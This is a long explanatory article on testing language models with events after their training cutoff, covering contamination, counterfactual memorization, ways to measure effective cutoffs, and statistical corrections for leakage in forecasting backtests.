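# Using events after a model's training cutoff to tell disposition from memorization

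## Testing a model on events it was never trained on

A large language model learns from text that stops at some date, so its training text cannot cover later events. Researchers test models on these events because they help separate two explanations of an answer. The model may be repeating something from that text, or the answer may reflect how it would respond to that kind of question whether or not it had read about the event.

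In a referendum on 29 November 2026, 59.8% of Swiss voters backed a nationwide ban on the sale and use of noisy fireworks, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export rules* (2026). A researcher could give a model the official summary of the proposal and ask it to vote yes or no, as Barmettler (2026) did in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* with 48 earlier Swiss votes. If the model's training text runs into December 2026, a yes may only repeat the published result or a newspaper editorial's position, but if the text stops in June 2026, the model cannot be repeating the result.

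The model can still be repeating an opinion, because the argument over the Swiss fireworks ban was under way well before the vote. A counter-proposal had already failed by 26 June, when Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on nationwide fireworks restrictions* (2026) appeared. The positions are older still. Reuters' *Swiss vote to ban noisy fireworks* (2026) describes animal-rights campaigners on one side and defenders of individual freedom on the other.

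### Training and the cutoff

*SoK*, a survey of research on memorization (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), describes the stages in which developers train a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it in documents, mostly web pages and books. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts paired with good responses and trains it to produce those responses. In the last stage, people rate the model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that rate well. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

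Post-training strongly influences the opinions a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 model separately on two datasets. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer to questions about immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Across the paper's experiments, supervised fine-tuning generally set the model's expressed values, and standard preference training afterwards changed them little. This complicates dating a model's knowledge, because post-training text has its own dates and may be more recent than the pretraining text.

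A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data end, according to its developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026. Anthropic lists the same month for the later Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. A model's effective cutoff, the date at which its knowledge of a subject actually runs out, can differ from the stated one. A post-cutoff event is one that happens after the effective cutoff, so the same event can be post-cutoff for one model but not for another. For example, Fable 5.1's training data may well cover the March 2026 vote in which the Swiss approved separate taxation of spouses, but Claude Sonnet 5's probably do not, because Anthropic puts the end of that model's reliable knowledge in January.

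### Memorization and contamination

A model memorizes particular content from its training data when it stores that content in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It recalls the content when it reproduces it in an answer. Hartmann and colleagues describe memorization roughly as learning with very little generalization, and they concede that nobody has clearly separated memorization from generalization. Repeating a fact needs no generalization, imitating a person's style needs some, and writing a new story needs a great deal.

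A correct answer does not show whether the model recalled it or worked it out. If the training text says that Anna is a student of Professor Berg and that Berg teaches at Uppsala, a model can infer that Anna studies at Uppsala without having read that anywhere. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a plainer example. Many models can count from 1 to 1000, and the sequence is surely in their training data, but a model that has learned how counting works does not need to recall it.

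A test is contaminated when a model's training data contain its questions, their answers, or text that gives the answers away. Even a little contamination can raise scores. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in some texts inserted into the training data of one of them. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single inserted copy of a test question raised accuracy on three standard tests. Performance on other questions from the same tests mostly did not improve, and on one test it fell, so the models had learned answers with almost no gain in the ability the tests were designed to measure.

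It is less clear whether reworded copies do the same damage. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrased or translated test items also inflated scores, but Wei and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of multiple-choice questions did not enable their model to answer the originals. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters, small by commercial standards. They also found that larger models memorize from fewer copies, so it would be unwise to rely on rewording as a safeguard.

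### Disposition, stance and value

An evaluator usually wants to know a model's dispositions, meaning what it would do across a range of circumstances, including ones it has never encountered. Forecasting skill and a habit of siding with the weaker party in a dispute are both dispositions in this sense.

A stance is a model's position on one question, such as whether it supports the fireworks ban. A value is a disposition to weigh some consideration in the same direction across many questions. A model that opposes the ban has a stance, but to conclude that it values individual liberty, we would want to see it also give weight to liberty in its answers about helmet laws, sugar taxes and Sunday trading, including where liberty favours the other political camp.

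Bhatia and colleagues define a value more narrowly. They ask a model 50 questions on a topic, collect five answers to each, and average the probabilities that the answers support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. If support for immigration dominates, they call this a pro-immigration value. This is easy to measure, but the result would be the same for a model that weighs some underlying consideration and for one that has absorbed many articles in favour of immigration.

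### Counterfactual memorization

In principle, one can measure exactly how much a model's performance on a text comes from having seen it. Ghosh and colleagues motivate this measurement with a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker both memorize a paragraph of German and recite it without a mistake. The German speaker could have guessed much of it from grammar and meaning, so the English speaker relied more on memorization. A good measure should therefore subtract how well the model could have done without seeing the text.

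Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training example x as

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S ]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that the training procedure A produces from it, and M measures how well that model performs on x. E is the average over many random subsets and training runs. The score is the average performance on x of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without it. A score near zero means that including x in the training data made little or no difference, however well the models perform on it.

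To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of roughly 300. Their measure, M, was the share of tokens a model predicted correctly. Routine notices about stock options, which exist in many near-identical copies, scored about 0.04. A news story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that were not. After unusual text such as capitals or tables, reports of specific events were the most common kind of text in the upper-middle range of scores, which complicates testing models on the news.

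Each of those models had about 112 million parameters. Only the developer of a current commercial model could repeat the exercise on it, because this requires the training data and procedure, and even the developer would have to pay for many full training runs. Other methods estimate memorization with less training. *TRAP* (2026) uses only two models, trained on complementary halves of the data, but its results are noisy. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining altogether. It measures how a model's performance on a batch of text changes after the model trains on that batch, then subtracts the change over the same period on text the model never trains on. This gives an average for the batch, and it requires saved copies of the model from throughout training and a record of when the model trained on each text. These are available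 for open research models but generally not for commercial ones.

Deleting one article about the fireworks vote from the training data would change little, because hundreds of others report the result. A model can also learn the result without ever seeing the test question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that the same later state of the world determines both the outcome and the text written about it, so a model can pick up the outcome from any of that text. Ideally, an evaluator would compare against a model that has read nothing that reveals the result. A training cutoff before the event comes close to this with no extra work, because every report of an outcome is written after it.

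### The calendar as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researcher's control sort cases into groups that the researcher would otherwise have had to create. Here the cases are sorted by date. The Swiss authorities set the date of the fireworks vote and Anthropic set its model's cutoff, each without regard to the other, and the order of those dates meant that the model could not have read the result. This is about the best method available for large models that are already trained. According to Wei and colleagues, memorization in such models can be measured precisely only where some natural randomization exists.

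Splitting events by date is a weaker test, though, than randomly choosing which items a model is trained on. Counterfactual memorization compares the same item across models that were and were not trained on it, whereas a cutoff usually gives the tester one model and different items on each side of the date. A cutoff test therefore depends on the date being right, nothing from after the date reaching the model, and the events on the two sides being comparable.

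A model's published knowledge cutoff can be earlier than the end of its training data. Anthropic's table of models lists February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Haiku 4.5, meaning the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. But according to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the model was trained on data up to July 2025. A tester who used February as the boundary would treat five months of events as unseen, though the model may have been trained on text about them.

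Later information can reach the model through its weights, if the developer continues training after the stated date, through a search tool, or through the wording of the question, which is easy to overlook. For example, the Swiss parliament has had to draft a law on fireworks since the ballot, so a question that mentions "the forthcoming fireworks law" reveals how the vote went.

Results from before and after the cutoff can be compared only if the two sets of questions are similar. A drop after the cutoff may mean that the later questions are harder, although it is usually read as a sign of contamination, as *Test of Time* (2025) describes. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports hit rates for GPT-4.1 of 74.4% in the earlier periods and 72.8% in the later ones. It draws no conclusion about contamination from the gap, because the two groups also differed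 in how many papers they contained and possibly in the difficulty of their topics. Even questions on the same subject can be hard to compare. Swiss voters approved separate taxation of married couples in March 2026, then in November rejected a plan to keep taxing them jointly on better terms. The votes fall on either side of a June cutoff, but the March result, if the model has memorized it, is a strong hint about November. Models also have more legitimate information about periods close to their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage.

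A tester who only wants a score unaffected by recall can test the model only on events after its training cutoff, with no need for comparable earlier events. But the tester then can't estimate how much recall contributed to the model's results on older material.

### Questions with and without a true answer

The question "Will the fireworks initiative pass?" had a true answer by the end of 29 November. A model with a June cutoff can give a probability in July, and the tester can score it in December. Testers can also use factual questions about recent events, or programming problems published after the cutoff, which they score by running the model's code. In all these cases, the answer becomes available too late to be in the training data but in time for the tester to score the model.

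The method is much less useful for a question that calls for a judgment, such as "Should Switzerland ban noisy fireworks?" The vote established what most Swiss voters wanted, but a model that answers no has not made an error, so there is no correct answer to score against. The cutoff keeps the result of the vote out of the training text, but a model answering a moral or political question might still be reciting an opinion it was trained on. People had written plenty about animal suffering and personal freedom long before anyone scheduled this ballot. Even a stance on a question that nobody had discussed before the cutoff would be only one piece of evidence for a value, because a value, unlike a forecast, concerns a whole pattern of answers.

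## Finding the date where a model's knowledge ends

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that a model's answers about later events may be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that they do not offer it as a guarantee that the model saw nothing later. An error of a few months hardly matters to most users, but it matters to a tester, who may count recalled outcomes as predictions if the date is too early and will discard usable events if it is too late.

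Developers also mean different things by the stated date, which may cover only the pretraining data. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026), which compares stated and measured dates, reports that Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but January 2025 for some subjects. It lists no official date for the DeepSeek and Qwen models tested.

### Why knowledge ends early or late

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "effective cutoff", showed that old web pages are one reason a model's knowledge ends early. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new crawl contains much old text. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or a citation number, so old versions of a page accumulate. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, include a full copy of Wikipedia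 from March 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in those data are versions from before 2023, and the model fits the mid-2019 versions best.

Training text also covers recent events thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model whose training text stops in June 2026 has been trained on far more text about a vote in 2023 than about the Swiss tax vote of March 2026. Li and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 5.5 fit this explanation. Anthropic gives the model's cutoff as June 2026, but its accuracy on financial facts starts to fall with those from October 2025 and is lowest for those from June 2026.

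Post-training can make the effective cutoff later, because its data may be newer than the pretraining text. Paleka and colleagues warn that even people's ratings of answers can leak a little information about later events. Two OpenAI models seem to have information from after their stated cutoffs. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 April for GPT-6 Astra, but Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of both did not fall to its low level until June. The June estimate for Sol is uncertain, since estimates from resampled questions ranged from March to June. The cause of the gap is unknown. It could be post-training text, but some of the facts may also have circulated before the month the researchers assigned to them.

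A system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's first message, can also supply recent facts. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Even a tester who knows the correct cutoff has to control the prompt, usually by calling the model through the developer's programming interface instead of the app, and switch off web search.

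### Measuring the effective cutoff

To date a model's knowledge of Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of its most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed each model's perplexity on each version, which for a text of n tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it, so a low perplexity means the model predicts the text well. Cheng and colleagues dropped the most extreme 5% of perplexity values in each month, averaged the rest, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. News articles don't have monthly versions, so for the *New York Times* they looked for the month when perplexity on new articles began to rise.

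Three models trained on a dataset called the Pile fitted the March 2020 version of Wikipedia best, which is the version the Pile includes three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff. LLaMA's training data contained a Wikipedia copy from August 2022, yet the model best fitted versions from several years earlier. One model can therefore have different cutoffs for different sources, and each cutoff depends on the number of copies as well as the date of the newest one.

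This method requires the probability a model gives each token, which developers of closed models generally do not release in full. Checking the result also requires the training data. Ai2 could verify its estimates for Olmo, its open model, by looking up which document versions were in its training data (*Tracing knowledge cutoffs*, 2025). Ai2 tried the same analysis on some closed models but could not confirm the results.

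Asking questions about dated events works on any model. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model turned some of them into about 8,400 questions, and the researchers kept the 1,713 whose answers they judged nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades closely matched those of two human raters. An algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for points where the average dropped.

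Scores for xAI's Grok-4 stayed at about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff the researchers list for it. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops reflect separate phases of training. That may be right for some models, but their results show a first drop in February 2023 for at least twelve models from nine companies, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a phase of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder then, or the public web data that all these companies use may have become sparser.

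The estimated cutoff can differ by years depending on what the questions are about. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models to pick the correct value of US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from a short list. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models only a date and asked what had happened next, then looked for the last month in which they still tended to recall an outcome. The table compares some of the results with the stated cutoff dates. Li and colleagues' dates mark the first month of low accuracy, so by definition they are slightly later than the others.

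| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | News (Pęzik and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | US financial figures (Qian and colleagues) |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | US financial figures (Qian and colleagues) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | Past outcomes by date (Jia) |
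| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Chinese and US financial facts (Li and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Past outcomes by date (Jia) |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Chinese and US financial facts (Li and colleagues) |

Llama 3.3's knowledge clearly extended past 2021, since it could answer news questions from well after that. It lacked exact monthly figures, which few documents repeat. Even within finance, Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of market movements ended in March 2026, while its knowledge of economic policy ended in August, two months after the stated cutoff. A tester using referendums should therefore measure the cutoff on referendums or similar political news.

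All these dates are based on averages, so a model may still know individual events from after its accuracy has fallen to a low level, particularly the most widely reported ones. Li and colleagues make the same point about their own estimates.

### Asking the model what it knows

The cheapest check is to ask the model itself, but models are poor at dating their own knowledge. Grok-4 gave a cutoff about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, two years before the point where Pęzik and colleagues found its knowledge ending. (Models' sense of today's date is a separate matter.)

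Asking about particular events is more informative. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, needed claims that GPT-4o-mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, could not check from memory. For each of 20 news topics, they asked the model when the event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, which facts it could recall and how confident it was. They kept only the eight topics on which the model reported no reliable knowledge, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a Baltimore bridge.

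In the second stage, they asked GPT-4o-mini on what basis it judged each of 800 false claims that another model had written about the eight events. Its answer was no reliable basis for 398 claims and general knowledge for 370. The share without a basis was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy theories about the Forum are much older than that meeting. This stage was useful because an event can be new to a model while most claims about it are familiar.

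One of the eight events was Project 2025, a plan for reorganizing the US government. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, set it up in 2022, more than a year before the cutoff, and the study's list of true claims includes that date. Another was "Murder, Homicide, and Violent-Crime Cases", a category of news with no single date. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that both stages rely on the model's own reports and that they did not inspect its training data.

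A model may also claim not to know a fact that it can recall. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated facts. They asked for each value in two multiple-choice questions, one with plain options and one with every option paired with a statement that the model either knew the value or was guessing. GPT-5 claimed not to know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but picked the exact price from four options. It answered correctly on 61% of all the facts it claimed not to know, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Its accuracy on these facts was 75% for those from before its measured cutoff and 33% for those from after it. A tester who kept only the events that GPT-5 claimed not to know would therefore keep many that it could recall. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error and kept claiming to know facts dated up to seven quarters after the point where its accuracy had fallen to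 chance.

Whether a model gives information about an event can also depend on the prompt. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. Paleka and colleagues caution that it may have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit by Xi.

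If the answer was a guess, the example shows only that the prompt made the model more willing to answer. Even that makes a cutoff harder to measure. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, the same version of GPT-4o stopped answering correctly for events after the end of October 2023, almost exactly its stated cutoff, but it also declined 99% of the questions about later events. We cannot tell from those refusals whether the model had nothing to recall or had learned in post-training to decline. Multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option avoid this difficulty.

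### Choosing a safe date

The most reliable boundary is the model's release date, provided its weights do not change afterwards, because nobody can train a model on events that have not happened. Anyone can check that public weights have not changed. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, the tester relies on the developer to keep the weights behind a version name fixed, so the exact version belongs in the write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 came out almost three months before the Swiss fireworks vote, so the vote falls after this boundary.

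If too few events remain after the release date, the tester can start from the stated cutoff and add a buffer. Paleka and colleagues think a few months is prudent. Three months would have been enough for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.6 Sol, three months would have set the boundary in mid-May, before the month in which Li and colleagues place the end of its knowledge, but four would have been enough. Developers are releasing models sooner after their cutoffs, so a buffer this long increasingly reaches the release date anyway.

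The tester should then ask about each remaining event, using details that nobody could have predicted. "Did the fireworks ban pass?" is a poor question because half of all guesses would be right. Asking the model to choose the yes vote from 55.1%, 57.4%, 59.8% and 62.3% is better, and asking several such questions is better still. The tester can also put the same questions to a model trained before the events. Li and colleagues did this with four Qwen2.5 models, which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. If an older model does much better than chance, the questions contain clues to the answers.

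Finally, the tester should repeat the analysis with the boundary moved, for example to the stated cutoff, to three months later and to the release date, because the choice of boundary can change the result a lot. Jia removed the dates from economic data and asked models to work them out. One model dated 11 of 16 months correctly after a fixed calendar boundary, but only 3 of 8 after its own measured cutoff. More than half of the months in the first window fell before that cutoff, so the higher score may partly reflect memorization rather than skilled inference.

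Eight cases are too few to conclude much from, and choosing a later, safer date leaves even fewer. Suppose a tester in early December 2026 can write seven good questions about each week's news, roughly the density of LLMLagBench. For GPT-6 Astra, that gives about 220 questions on events after the stated cutoff, but only about 90 on events after the release date of 3 September. If the model gets around half of them right, using the later date increases the margin of error from roughly seven percentage points to ten. For rarer events, such as national referendums, there may be only a handful of cases.

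As time passes, more events occur after a model's cutoff that a tester can use. But if the tester switches to a newer model, anything that happened before its release might be in its training data, so the tester has to measure the cutoff again.

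## Why comparing results before and after the cutoff is not enough

The obvious way to test a model for memorization is to compare its scores on material from before and after its training cutoff and treat a drop as a sign of it. In March 2023, for example, Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

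Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, turned such observations into a statistical test. They collected about 8,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often each problem's name appeared in public code on GitHub, where people post solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a cutoff of September 2021. A model that repeats solutions should do better on problems that appear often on GitHub, but only if they came out before the cutoff. The first version of the paper, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), reports that for GPT-4, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case if the problem came out before the cutoff, with no association for later problems.

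For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rise was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first version still counted this as evidence of contamination. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues required a statistically significant difference between the associations before and after the cutoff, and they named only GPT-4 in their conclusion.

Comparing how strongly popularity is associated with scores before and after the cutoff has an advantage over comparing average scores. If later problems are harder, scores fall on obscure and popular problems alike, but if popularity helped before the cutoff for some reason other than memorization, it should still help a little afterward. The association can't be measured if the model fails every problem, as GPT-4 did on the 72 later problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles.

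Much later work compares only the averages before and after the cutoff. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 yes/no questions from a prediction market. Eleven models had questions from both before and after their cutoffs, and all eleven were more accurate on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Douven attributes this to contamination and does not separately account for models knowing more about the period near their cutoff. The cutoff dates are also doubtful. Douven puts GPT-5.4's cutoff in September 2024, but Zhang and Stadie put it in August 2025. If the later date is right, GPT-5.4 may have trained on the outcomes of about 129 of the 181 questions that Douven counts as unseen.

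Scores can also start to fall before the cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which builds questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff, found this pattern in some models, probably because their training data contained little from the months just before the cutoff.

### Contamination without a fall in scores

*Test of Time* showed that the pattern depends heavily on how the tester writes the questions. Its researchers had a language model, o4-mini, write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months. Each question had one definite answer that took several reasoning steps to reach. Eight models, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, did no worse on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. On average, their accuracy on those questions was 2.2 percentage points higher.

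The researchers then blanked out key terms in the abstracts of 400 of these papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Those drops are small, and one model improved slightly under one of the three scoring methods. On abstracts from an earlier dataset, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models.

The contrast may have more to do with the task than with the wording, because filling in a blank is a different task from a multi-step derivation. A second experiment in *Test of Time* keeps the task fixed. The researchers had o4-mini rewrite problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems dated by the contest in which they appeared, so that the original solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on original problems dated after their cutoffs, but showed no such decline on the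 rewritten ones. Rewording had less effect on questions based on Wikipedia's news pages, where GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0.

The researchers also studied Olmo 2, a model whose training data are public. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a given answer. They chose 40 papers that the model had certainly trained on and ranked 10,000 training documents by influence. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. The first figure is unsurprising, because a blanked abstract is nearly a copy of the paper's text. The second is more useful, because it shows that a known training document can have little measured influence on the answers to questions drawn from it.

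Similar scores before and after the cutoff are therefore weak evidence that a test is free of contamination, as *Test of Time* warns. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow online discussions, found that models did not do consistently better on Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 than on Hacker News threads from early 2026. It sees no sign of memorization in this result but concedes that contamination remains possible. However, the threads come from different websites, and if the older ones were harder, that could have hidden a benefit from memorization.

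### A fall in scores without contamination

Zhang and Stadie showed the opposite error on five recent models: GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3. They used yes/no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and forecasting sites, and kept only those that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. If the stated dates are right, no model could have memorized the outcomes.

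To allow for difficulty, they scored each forecast against the crowd's:

s = (c₀ − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here P is the model's probability, c₀ is the crowd's probability recorded before the outcome, and Y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Each squared term is a Brier score, so s is positive when the model did better than the crowd. They then split each model's questions at the median date and compared the halves, as a tester would compare results before and after a cutoff. Four of the five models scored significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check would have flagged all four for leakage.

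MiniMax-M3, the exception, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited every model's questions to those months, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The result also suggests that the stated cutoffs were roughly right, because a model with a much later true cutoff should have stood out.

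Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to the recency effect, the legitimate change in a model's performance as events get further from its cutoff. A model trained up to September 2024 has information about who was leading an election campaign or losing a war that month. This helps it forecast November 2024 but is of little use for 2026. The questions or the accuracy of the crowd may also have changed over the period, and the test with matched dates cannot separate this from the recency effect. In either case, the model had not memorized the answers, so the gaps were false signs of memorization.

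### Why more data cannot settle it

A backtest score mixes skill, which the tester wants to measure, with recency and leakage. Zhang and Stadie write the model's average loss (its Brier score, where lower is better) as

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Here x is a question's difficulty, and g is the time from the cutoff to the question's resolution, which is negative for questions resolved before the cutoff. The honest loss m₀ is the loss the model would have had using only legitimate information, and it reflects both skill and recency. L is the reduction in loss due to leakage, which is zero for questions resolved after the cutoff.

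The tester observes only the loss m. For questions after the cutoff, m equals the honest loss. For questions before the cutoff, the honest loss could be anything from m up to 1, the worst possible Brier score. The inflation B, the average of L over the pre-cutoff questions, could therefore be as low as 0 or as high as 1 minus the average observed loss. Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this range is consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had earlier proved a related result, without treating recency separately.

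Suppose a model's average loss before the cutoff is 0.15. The inflation could then be anything from 0 to 0.85, and testing on ten thousand more questions would only make the estimate of 0.15 more precise. The upper end is absurd, since it would require the honest model to be certain and wrong every time. If we assume the honest model would have done no worse than answering 50% to every question, which gives a loss of 0.25, the inflation could still be as high as 0.10. That is more than any of the false alarms above.

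For the same reason, a confidence interval for the difference in scores is not a confidence interval for contamination. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* makes this point about the small gap in its hit rates, which had an interval from −5.3 to 8.5 percentage points.

Any estimate of leakage therefore needs an assumption or evidence from outside the backtest. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) used a language model to score companies' earnings calls for the risk of a credit downgrade, and found that the scores did not predict downgrades any better before the model's cutoff than after it. This counts against leakage if the calls were equally informative in both periods, an assumption the paper states explicitly.

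### How much a partial memory is worth

Leakage does not require the model to remember the answer outright. Suppose a tester gives a model trained into December 2026 the information available in July and asks for the probability that the Swiss will ban noisy fireworks. Using only that information, the model would say 30%. But it has also read articles about the result, which pull its forecast towards the truth. Zhang and Stadie describe the pull as

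P = (1 − w) × P_hon + w × Y

P_hon is the honest forecast, here 0.3, and w measures how much of the leaked information the model uses, from 0 for none to 1 for full recall. The ban passed, so Y is 1. If w is 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. This lowers the loss from (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225, a reduction of 0.3675, which is 75% of the reduction from full recall.

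The general formula follows in one step. The pull multiplies the model's error by 1 − w, so it multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². If b₀ is the honest loss, the saving is

b₀ − (1 − w)² b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Even with w at 0.3, the model gets 51% of the full benefit. The size of the benefit depends just as much on the honest loss. If the model would have given the ban a 90% chance anyway, its honest loss would have been 0.01, and perfect recall could reduce its loss by no more than that. Leakage inflates scores most on outcomes that were surprising and widely reported, so the share of test questions that a model has seen is a poor measure of how much its score is inflated.

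The formula assumes that leaked text always moves a forecast towards the truth. If a model confuses the fireworks vote with the failed counter-proposal, its forecast would move away from the truth. Partial recall also has a disproportionate benefit because the formula squares the error. For programming problems that a model either solves or fails, the inflation is w(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the chance of solving the problem without recall, so half the recall produces only half the inflation.

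### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate leakage. The first, regression discontinuity, assumes that a model's performance without leakage would change gradually over time. The model can only have memorized outcomes from before the cutoff, so a sudden rise in loss at the cutoff measures the leakage just before it.

The tester takes the questions that resolved within, say, 90 days of the cutoff and estimates the average loss on each side of it, adjusting for difficulty. If the loss is 0.14 just before the cutoff and 0.20 just after, the estimated leakage is 0.06. The tester then repeats the calculation at placebo dates, where the difference should be close to zero because the model has no cutoff there.

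If the stated cutoff is several months too early, the model may have memorized outcomes on both sides of it, and the jump in results will appear later. Even with the right date, two things can shrink the jump. Web crawlers take time to collect reports of an event, so the training data may contain little about the final weeks before the cutoff. Some questions are also practically decided before they formally resolve, such as an election with a runaway favourite, and a model can legitimately do well on those just after its cutoff. A small jump therefore does not rule out substantial leakage of earlier outcomes.

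The tester can also make the opposite error. If a forecasting site started posting harder questions in the month of the cutoff, the tester would see a jump in the results that had nothing to do with memorization.

The jump also applies only to questions near the cutoff. To correct the score for the whole earlier period, the tester has to extend the post-cutoff trend back in time and assume its shape. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for one version of GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, the correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve and the time span they used.

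### Comparing with a clean model

The other method, difference-in-differences, measures the recency effect on a second model, the control, that cannot have memorized the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's average loss rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.22 after it, while the control's loss on the same questions rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The control's rise of 0.03 cannot come from leakage, so the tester subtracts it from the tested model's rise of 0.08. The remaining 0.05 is the estimated inflation from leakage, and adding it to 0.14 gives a corrected loss of 0.19 for the earlier period.

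The control can be worse than the tested model, but the two models' losses would need to change by the same amount across the cutoff if there were no leakage. A weak control often breaks this condition because it makes poor use of recent information and so performs about equally badly before and after the cutoff. The calculation then counts the tested model's legitimate recency effect as leakage. If the control has a stronger recency effect than the tested model, the calculation underestimates leakage.

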